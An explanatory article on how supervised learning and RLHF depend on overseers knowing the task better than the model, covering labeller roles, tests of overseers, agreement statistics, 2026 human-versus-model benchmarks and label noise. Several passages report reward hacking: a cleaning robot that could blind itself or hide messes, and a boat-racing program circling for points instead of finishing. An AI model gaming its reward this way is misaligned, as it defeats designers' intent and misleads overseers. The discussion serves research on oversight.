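# Supervised and reinforcement learning when overseers understand the task better than the model

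## What it means for overseers to know better

Machine learning gets a computer program to do a task by adjusting it against examples or scores, so that nobody has to write out every step. People supply many of those examples and scores by naming what is in a photograph, writing sample answers, picking the better of two replies, or writing the rule that scores a program. Most machine learning rests on the premise, usually unstated, that these people are more capable than the model in every respect relevant to the task. When this premise holds, somebody can see the model's mistakes and correct them. Without it, scores still go up during training, but nobody involved can be sure that the model is getting better at what they wanted.

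Overseers are all the people whose knowledge shapes the training. They include labellers, who supply the answers, worked examples or judgments that become training data, and designers, who decide what to train for and write the instructions, tests and scoring rules. One person may do both jobs on a small project, but larger projects divide them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave hired contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had them compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. Both groups have to understand the task better than the model, because the contractors' knowledge went into the judgments and the researchers' knowledge went into everything else.

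### Labels, loss, policy and reward

In supervised learning, each item of training data pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. An introductory textbook from Runestone Academy compares this to studying with flashcards, with the question on the front and the correct answer on the back. The model guesses, and a formula called the loss measures how far the guess is from the label. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

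For sorting things into categories, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

loss = −log p(label | input)

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf, and the model puts 90% on "wolf" and 10% on "dog". If the label is "wolf", the loss is about 0.1 and training changes little. If the labeller labelled it "dog" by mistake, the loss is about 2.3 and training pushes the model away from the right answer, because the loss is calculated from the label, not the actual animal.

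We therefore need a separate term, ground truth, for the correct answer, or the true quality of an output, whether or not any overseer knows it. The Runestone Academy textbook notes that people sometimes call the labelled data itself "ground truth", which assumes that the labels are correct. The classroom picture of supervised learning rests on the same assumption. Amca's lecture slides on neural networks, *Learning with and without a Teacher*, describe a teacher who knows the environment, and so can supply the desired response, and a network that does not know it.

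In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a number, called the reward, that grades what it did without showing it the correct answer. The model, seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions, is called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Turing (1950) described this basic design, in which the machine is built so that whatever came just before a punishment signal becomes less likely to recur, and whatever came just before a reward becomes more likely to. Turing also noted that if a pupil gets only rewards and punishments from the teacher, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of them.

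A reward can come from a designer's rule, such as the score in a game, or from people's judgments of the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers judge outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

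Turing described learning as a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher". Training still produces exactly that, and whether the behaviour is also good depends on the teacher.

### Four abilities

"More capable" can refer to several abilities, as a primary-school teacher marking long division shows. The teacher can do every sum and see at a glance which answers are wrong. The teacher also knows that some pupils will copy from a neighbour if marks go only to final answers, and so asks for the working. When a child who usually gets everything right starts putting the remainder in the wrong place, the teacher notices within a day or two.

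The same teacher could not write a doctoral thesis in molecular genetics. The teacher could still recognise a muddled paragraph in one, or a conclusion that does not follow from its own chapter, but not a contaminated sample. The teacher could easily guess that a rule demanding two hundred references will produce padding, but would find it much harder to guess how a student might choose a control group to make the result look better. If the laboratory work went wrong in the third month, the teacher would have had no way of knowing at the time.

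Knowing better can involve four abilities: doing the task, recognising a good result, foreseeing how someone could satisfy a scoring rule in the wrong way, and noticing that something has gone wrong. Training methods differ in which of these abilities they require.

Labels and demonstrations (worked examples that the model learns to imitate) need overseers who can do the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that demonstrations require a user who already knows roughly the best way to behave, and that copying such a user does not typically lead to performance far above human level. Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the task. For example, a person has no good way to act out the movements of a robot with many joints and a body nothing like ours.

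To compare two outputs, a labeller only has to recognise which is better. This appealed to Christiano and colleagues because they wanted to train on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. They used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how anyone would write a reward for one by hand.

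Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They make an exception for bare yes-or-no outputs, because judging one takes the same knowledge as answering the question. They think evaluation becomes easier again once the model has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That seems right for a mathematical proof but less obviously right for a medical opinion, where the explanation may rely on facts that the labeller cannot check either.

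Whether a labeller knows better than the model also depends on what the labeller is judging. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise a won game of Go. But a strong player comparing Move 37 with a conventional move would probably have picked the conventional one, and a model trained on that comparison would have learned to play worse.

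Overseers can miss a flaw because they lack a single piece of knowledge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. The summary reads well and the story does have a king, but he is "Minecraft Steve" and his kingdom is in a video game. A labeller who has never heard of Minecraft could easily pass the summary as correct. The study's labellers found about 50% more flaws in answers when they had critiques written by a model, so people working alone were missing many of them. The paper also treats answering a question, telling whether an answer has flaws and describing a flaw as separate skills. As the models it tested grew, their ability to describe flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them.

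Foresight is a separate skill, and designers need it to write tests and scoring rules because they write them before seeing what the model will do. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when there are no messes in view. The robot could earn it by cleaning, but also by switching off its own vision or covering the messes with something it can't see through. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case from a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded points, and the program learned to collect plenty of them by circling around a group of targets without ever finishing the race. Those designers could surely tell a finished race from a boat going in circles, and could probably have steered to the finish themselves, but they lacked the foresight that their method required.

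The opposite case, in which the program outperforms its overseer, is older. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it after 8 to 10 hours of machine play. It started from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. Samuel could not have demonstrated play at that level, but he did not need to, because he only wanted the program to win and the rules of checkers determine who has won. A weaker player could therefore safely set the goal.

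Once a system is running, overseers need to notice its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues worry that systems will meet inputs unlike their training data and silently make bad decisions. They contrast a program that only makes recommendations, where a person still decides what to do, with one that controls an industrial process directly and can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Expertise is only part of the ability to notice mistakes, because an engineer who could spot the fault in a log within a minute can't help if nobody opens the log. Overseers also have limited access to what happens inside the system. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

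### The premise as a stated assumption

Most explicit statements of the premise come from researchers who worried that it would stop holding. In May 2016 Paul Christiano asked how to arrange rewards so that an agent, A, that learns to maximise them will also behave well, which he called the reward engineering problem. To make the problem manageable, Christiano assumed access to a second agent, H, that is "smarter" than A and makes good decisions. The assumption was deliberately generous, but Christiano argued that even a smarter H could misjudge what A had done.

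Seven years later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) applied the assumption to the whole field, writing in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that traditional machine learning focuses on humans supervising models weaker than themselves. They added that learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences both assume high-quality human supervision, and asked what would happen to that supervision when a model writes a million lines of complicated code that no person can follow. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point but allows the supervisor to be a stronger model, as in knowledge distillation, where one model trains on the outputs of a better one. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, repeated the 2023 sentence almost word for word. The report described AI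 agents that had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weak supervisor.

These statements are not equivalent. "Smarter" refers to general ability, and a very smart overseer may know nothing about the task. "High-quality supervision" refers to how good the labels are, and someone the model outperforms at other tasks can still provide good labels. The premise is narrower than the first statement because it covers only what is relevant to the task, but it is strict within the task, where a single missing ability makes it false. The historical claim cannot cover all of "traditional machine learning", since Samuel's program had overtaken its designer at checkers by 1959. It fits best where the training signal comes from human judgment and no set of rules determines the right answer.

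### When there is no correct answer

Each example so far has had a correct answer. The animal in the photograph is a wolf, and the boat has not finished the race. There is no such ground truth about which of two birthday poems is nicer, so it is not obvious what an overseer who "knows better" would know.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what it means for overseers to know better depends on the labellers' role. If they are extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, the best labeller is the one who most reliably predicts what the designers would have said, and the designers can overrule anyone. If they are giving evidence about a fact, they need expertise. If they are giving evidence about what a community finds offensive, they need no special qualification, but the group has to be representative. (What a community finds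 offensive is also a fact, and a model trained on enough of that community's writing might estimate it better than any single labeller could.) Finally, a representative panel may have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Its decision then sets the standard, so there is no earlier answer that the model could know better than the panel does.

When a question has only one true answer, two labellers who disagree cannot both be right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such disagreement noise, and recommends giving clearer instructions and correcting mistakes. When labellers have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, the same paper calls disagreement signal and recommends that designers record it. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a broader move in the field away from the idea that every item has a single true label.

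Designers can also create a right answer by writing a rule for labellers to follow. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which surveys what individuals believe, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one belief that the designers have written into the guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, a labeller can be wrong about whether a joke is offensive, because the question is whether the joke breaks the written rule.

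Real comparisons tend to mix the two kinds of question. For example, a labeller might prefer one of two replies about back pain because it is warmer and because it gives what they believe is the correct dose of a painkiller. The labeller can be wrong about the dose, but not about the warmth if labellers are there to say what they like. A single vote combines both judgments, and nobody reading the data afterwards can separate them. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate dimensions and deciding what role the labellers should play for each one.

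Someone who trains or approves a model can learn more from these distinctions than from asking whether people are smarter than the model. They can identify which parts of the task have a ground truth and which ability the planned method requires of overseers. Then they can check whether the overseers have that ability and, if not, decide whether to find other overseers or use another method.

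## Choosing overseers and testing whether they know better

A pharmacist is a good person to ask whether a dose of a painkiller is right, but has no special standing on whether a joke is offensive or how cheerful a chatbot should sound. Designers therefore need to decide what they want labellers' judgments for before they can say who is qualified to give them. In Coyne's account, the role that labellers play also affects what to ask them, how to check their answers and how to combine those answers:

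| Role | Whom to choose | Typical question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who predict the designers' answers well | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers, or with each other | Majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare them with each other | Majority |
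| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | The share of people giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the system produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Whatever is fair, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

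Coyne chooses the labellers' role by looking at what would make an answer right. The correct dose of a medicine does not depend on anybody's opinion, so labellers should give evidence about a fact. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on what a community thinks. The company can decide its chatbot's tone itself, and labellers only need to apply its taste. Coyne would let a representative panel decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a contested election, even though there is a fact about who won, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

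A check that suits one role can ruin another. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, in 2022, it wanted labellers to stand in for its own researchers. By Coyne's account, it tended to turn away applicants who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. That is sensible if the researchers' judgment is the target. Applied to a panel that is supposed to represent the public, the same filter would remove the people whose views the designers are least likely to share. (Designers can still check such a panel by drawing a second one and seeing whether the percentages come out about the same.)

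Vague instructions cause similar trouble. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One labeller might try to guess company policy while another follows their own conscience, and nobody could tell from the data who did which. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement between labellers in published work.

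For questions of fact, Coyne allows a majority vote, based on the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. But if each is right less than half the time, voting makes the label worse. At 40%, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding more labellers lowers that further. Voting helps much less when the labellers all make the same mistake.

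### From crowd workers to specialists

Early labellers needed few qualifications. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could give their contractors a sentence or two of instructions because almost anyone can see whether a simulated robot is doing a backflip. In 2022, Anthropic still relied on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Coyne reports that Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

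By 2026 researchers were often hiring by profession. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), certified psychiatrists rated chatbot replies. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) used CVs and one-on-one interviews to select 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management. The marking alone took more than 4,000 hours. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 AI researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and put the cost of their time at $119 an hour.

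These specialists evaluated models or competed with them rather than labelling training data, but labelling in the same fields requires the same knowledge. It also costs less than you might expect from the hourly rates. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, each expert's mistakes and personal views affect the model more.

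Some companies now supply expert overseers. Mercor, for example, recruits professionals and sells the data they produce to AI developers. A licence or an impressive employer is a good reason to expect that an overseer is knowledgeable, but designers still have to measure that knowledge on the task itself.

### Four tests of an overseer

The most direct test is to score overseers and the model on the same items, using answers that do not depend on either of them. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had a program lay out each picture puzzle, so they knew how many loops a tangle contained before anyone looked at it. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the experiments that people and models proposed, then scored the results on data that neither had seen. When nobody can build the answer into the item or find it by experiment, designers may have to wait for events to reveal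 it.

The test items should be a random sample of the real work. Picking items because models find them hard will make people look better than they are compared with models, and picking items because people find them hard will do the opposite.

Average scores may not show whether a labeller can correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model and a labeller each get 80 of 100 items right. If they miss the same 20, the labeller can't correct any of the model's mistakes. If the labeller gets those 20 right but misses 20 others, their labels would correct all 20 of the model's mistakes and teach it 20 new ones. Designers should therefore compare answers item by item, and separately for each type of item.

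A test like this usually measures whether people can do the task. To find out whether they can recognise a bad result, designers can take outputs they know are correct, insert mistakes into some of them, show overseers the whole set, and count how many of the mistakes they catch. Designers also need to count false alarms, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every mistake.

Suppose 40 of 200 outputs contain a planted error, and a labeller flags 28 of those 40 along with 8 of the 160 clean outputs. The labeller has caught 70% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean outputs. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

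Planted errors only test whether overseers catch the kinds of mistakes that the tester thought of, such as two swapped figures in a table. The model may make subtler mistakes that the tester would miss too, and the share that overseers miss can rise as training goes on. It helps to include real mistakes by the model that were discovered later, for example when a program crashed or a specialist spent a day checking one answer. Model-written critiques, like those that Saunders and colleagues gave their labellers, are another way to estimate what people miss on their own.

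Noticing an error is also different from fixing it. The third test is to let overseers edit a random half of the model's outputs, leave the other half alone, and score both halves without telling the judges which is which. Suppose the model is right on a share *p* of items, and the overseers repair a share *r* of its wrong outputs and spoil a share *s* of its right ones. Their editing raises accuracy only if:

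(1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × *s*

If overseers repair half of the wrong outputs and the model is right 60% of the time, they can spoil up to a third of the right outputs before they do more harm than good. If the model is right 90% of the time, they can spoil only about 5.6%, and at 98% the limit is about 1%. The same overseers can therefore go from improving the outputs to making them worse just because the model got better, so an editing test on last year's model is weak evidence about whether they would improve this year's outputs.

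Finally, designers can vary the time allowed, because an overseer may fail any of these tests for lack of time rather than knowledge. They might randomly assign some labellers five minutes per item and others an hour. If accuracy climbs with time, the overseers know enough and the designers should pay for longer sessions. If it stays flat, the project needs different people or a different method. The range should include the time that labellers will really get. Arnal and colleagues' experts took about five hours to mark six answers to a single question, which is a very different job from making each comparison in a few minutes.

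### Agreement is not accuracy

Many projects have no independent answers to test against, so they check whether labellers agree with each other. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each accept 90 of 100 outputs, and they give the same verdict on 90. Their verdicts must then fall like this:

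| | Second labeller accepts | Second labeller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller accepts | 85 | 5 |
| First labeller rejects | 5 | 5 |

If each had accepted 90% of outputs at random, both would have accepted 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For judging how these labellers handle bad outputs, kappa is more informative than the 90% agreement rate, because they both rejected only five of the 15 outputs that at least one of them rejected. If each had accepted half of the outputs and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

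Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labellers were right. Two people who have never heard of Minecraft will agree that a summary about a king called Steve describes a medieval kingdom. When a yes-or-no question has a true answer, each disagreement means that one of the two labellers is wrong. The labellers in the example disagreed on ten outputs, so they made at least ten mistakes between them, and their average accuracy can't be above 95%. It could be as low as 5%, because they could both have been wrong on all of the other 90 outputs.

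Designers can also raise agreement in ways that make labels less useful. If they tell all overseers to reject answers longer than 500 words, kappa will go up, but the labels will contain less information about whether the answers are true.

A test that measures only agreement with people cannot show that a model knows better than they do. Anthropic's TASTE test uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores models on how often they prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's labels 77% of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever that judgment led it to disagree with them. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by running the experiments to see what works, which is only possible for research with quick and measurable results.

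### When experts disagree

Jafari and colleagues tested how much experts agree on a task where a bad answer can be fatal. They collected 360 chatbot replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, to invented messages written as if by people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it, giving 8,640 ratings.

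For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead of kappa. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between the raters or random error. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' correlations ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Across all factors the correlation was 0.269, so roughly 27% of the variation came from differences between the replies. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the correlations, but no factor reached 0.60, the start of the guideline's "good" range.

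The low score on limits came largely from a difference in standards. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2.

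Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. This is convincing for the factor about limits, because whether a chatbot must say that it is not a professional is a policy question, which the designers or a representative panel would decide under Coyne's scheme. The explanation is weaker for correctness, which scored only 0.204 and which the scoring guide defined as conformity with clinical evidence. If two psychiatrists disagree about what the evidence supports, at least one of them is probably mistaken, and neither one's ratings can be used as ground truth for checking the other's.

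Some of the disagreement might also go away if raters compared replies instead of marking each one. A strict rater and a lenient one can give very different marks and still put two replies in the same order, so comparisons would remove differences that are due only to strictness.

Some details of the study call for caution. Its abstract reports the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, but its figures show very slightly more on replies that might reinforce hallucinations, and the least on ADHD. The paper also describes 5 as the best mark on every factor, but then interprets one psychiatrist's high marks on the harm factors as a sign that this person saw more danger. There were only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it is hard to know how typical the numbers are. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the study could not measure how often they would have disagreed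 with their own earlier marks.

### Where people still knew better in late 2026

People still do better than models on some visual tasks. ActiveVision, a test by Zhang and colleagues, has 85 picture puzzles that require looking back and forth, such as following a rope through a tangle and listing the labels it passes. In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and solved none of the puzzles in 11 of the 17 categories. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when a program had analyzed the picture incorrectly.

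GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model, and later tests show a smaller and less consistent gap. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people find easy. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts. It scored only 27.5% on counting. But in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026), the same model scored 82.7 on other counting problems, compared with 94.0 for people.

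Much of that difference probably comes from how Su and colleagues chose their questions. They kept only those that three people had all answered correctly, and then removed questions that models could already answer reliably. Their test is good for finding things that models can't do, but it exaggerates how far behind they are in general. Rasheed and colleagues give a more balanced picture, with scores out of 100:

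| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is in an image | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning about three-dimensional scenes | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Solving mathematical problems from images | 92.5 | 78.7 |

Developers can still expect ordinary labellers to know better than the model when the task is counting items on a shelf, but not when it is reading invoices. Models can fail at surprisingly simple visual tasks. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf with gaps big enough for two more books. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times, and every time they said there was no room.

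Experts also do better than models on executive decisions, according to Arnal and colleagues. Their 413 questions describe business problems in Europe and are based on cases experts had worked on. Each has a checklist of what a good answer should cover. An answer counts as a solution if it meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 for overall quality. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. The experts wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions, and other experts, who did not know which answers came from people, judged 92.4% of the human answers to be solutions.

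The gap between those two numbers is larger than the evidence supports. The people who answered the 33 questions had also written them, along with the checklists, so they knew exactly what the markers would look for. They had also rewritten each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model could satisfy no more than 60% of the checklist. The two percentages also come from different sets of questions. Better evidence is that the markers ranked the expert's answer above every model's answer in 74% of cases, although the markers did not agree closely with each other. Their agreement was between 0.34 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

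### Where models had moved ahead

Models have overtaken professionals on at least one kind of accounting task. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reports a test in which 12 licensed accountants were given four realistic scenarios where they had to close a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files and produce a table. The accountants averaged about five and a half years of experience and scored about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

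Barton works for Mercor, which sells expert data and so has a commercial interest in how people and models compare. A result this unflattering to experts may not help Mercor, though, and Barton writes that it considered not publishing. The design of the tasks is a bigger concern. The task writers had originally set out to defeat models, so they included many requirements that are easy to miss and build on each other, and overlooking one number could ruin the whole table. They expected a junior accountant to score only about 30%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, and the test did not cover dealing with clients.

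A table completed by one of these accountants would often be a bad training label. The result is weaker evidence about whether they could judge a table that the model had completed, because an accountant who misses a note on page 40 might still see that it matters if the model points to it. Barton tested only whether people could do the task, and we would need a planted-error test to find out what they could recognise.

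Jaffe and Sherburn compare experts and models on more senior work, choosing which AI experiments to run. Their eight tasks include selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate coding agent carries out everyone's experiments. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

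In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, scored 0.84, slightly behind the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a test of whether researchers know better than a model may be out of date before the training run it was meant for ends.

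These tasks suit models in one respect, because they give a quick and reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the multiplier of another model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That is weak evidence, because four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result, and the experts never had to work without the scores. None of the labelled submissions, from models or experts, contained a really new idea.

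The experts still had one advantage that matters for oversight. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A researcher who would score lower than a model overall might therefore still notice when the model's apparent improvement is due to chance.

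### The dispute over medicine

Doctors and AI advocates disagree about whether doctors still know better than the best models. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece that Medical Economics attributes to Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on them.

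Most importantly for oversight, they claim that doctors who correct an AI's mistakes are likely to make its performance worse. This is quite possible even with good doctors, because when a model is nearly always right, they have few mistakes to fix and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, likewise notes that AI systems can outperform people who have access to the same systems on difficult medical reasoning problems. It adds that such problems don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

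The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies behind it are simulations, not blinded experiments (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back*). He also cited a *Nature* article that found most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is practicing medicine. The association's guidance lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a doctor's lasting duties.

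Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* (The Medical Republic, 2026) quotes a report that two of the four authors stand to benefit directly from the future they recommend. The association's members would lose work in that future.

In a LinkedIn reply quoted by The Medical Republic, Whyte allowed that Emanuel might have a point about the individual tasks, but denied that medicine is just "a collection of tasks." The concession about individual tasks matters because models are usually trained on such tasks. A doctor may be the better judge of a patient's care as a whole and still be a poor source of labels for a list of possible diagnoses.

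Whether overseers know better than the model also varies within medicine. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on understanding medical images, compared with a human reference score of 45.5. On microscope and pathology images it scored 23.8, compared with 82.0 for people. It could often find the right cell nucleus but had trouble identifying its type. A hospital that wants to train a model on its doctors' corrections would have to run the editing test separately for each kind of case and compare the results with what later proved to be wrong with the patients.

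## Training on labels and demonstrations

Supervised learning teaches a model to predict what the labeller would say, even when the labeller is wrong, because the loss depends on the label and not on the ground truth.

Suppose labellers see 100 photographs of wolves that all look much alike, and they label 70 of them "wolf" and 30 "dog". The model can't tell the photographs apart, so it gives "wolf" the same probability, *p*, every time. Its average loss is:

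average loss = −0.7 × log(*p*) − 0.3 × log(1 − *p*)

Suppose 70% of the labels for an example are "wolf" and the other 30% are a single different label. A model's average loss, called the cross-entropy, is about 1.39 if it puts 99% on "wolf", 0.76 at 90%, and 0.61 at 70%, which is the minimum. Cross-entropy is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of the labels. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this result, showing that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy is the average of all the experts who produced the data.

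Every animal was a wolf, so the model that put 99% on "wolf" was the closest of the three to the truth, but it had the highest loss. Further training would push its probability for "wolf" back towards 70%.

Designers can instead take only the model's most probable answer for each photograph. The model will then label all 100 photographs "wolf" and be right about every one, whereas the labellers were right about 70. The labellers' mistakes did no harm because they were in the minority among photographs that looked alike.

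### Random errors

The simplest kind of mistake is one that has nothing to do with the item. Suppose there are two categories, and each label has the same chance, *e*, of being wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why such mistakes do not change which classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) is best. A classifier that is wrong about a share *R* of items can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − *e*) × *R*, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, with probability *e* × (1 − *R*). Together these give:

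disagreement with the labels = *e* + *R* × (1 − 2*e*)

If the label error rate *e* is below one half, a classifier that makes fewer mistakes also disagrees with fewer labels. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 15% disagree with 23% and 29% of the labels, so training would pick the better one. If 60% of labels are wrong, they disagree with 59% and 57%, and training would pick the worse one.

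The formula also implies that a perfect classifier, with *R* = 0, disagrees with the labels at the rate *e*. If designers test it on labels that are 10% wrong, it will appear to make mistakes on 10% of items, and they may try to fix a model that is already more accurate than the labellers.

Random errors do make training more expensive. They shrink the gap between a good classifier and a bad one by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, and detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples. The amount of data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of noise in 1988, proved that the following number of labels is enough to choose well among *N* classifiers, if one of them is perfect:

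labels = 2 × ln(2*N*/*d*) / (*a*² × (1 − 2*e*)²)

Here *a* is the error rate that the chosen classifier must stay below, and *d* is the acceptable chance of failing to do so. With 1,000 classifiers, and both *a* and *d* set at 5%, the formula gives:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Data needed, compared with clean labels | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 | 8,500 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 13,200 |
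| 20% | 2.8 | 23,500 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 53,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 212,000 |

These totals are conservative, and Diochnos notes that Laird later proved a better bound. The main lesson is that a project can easily afford labellers who are wrong 10% of the time, but labellers only slightly better than a coin flip are very expensive even if they charge little.

Designers can also reduce random error with the majority votes described earlier. If three independent labellers are each right 90% of the time, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

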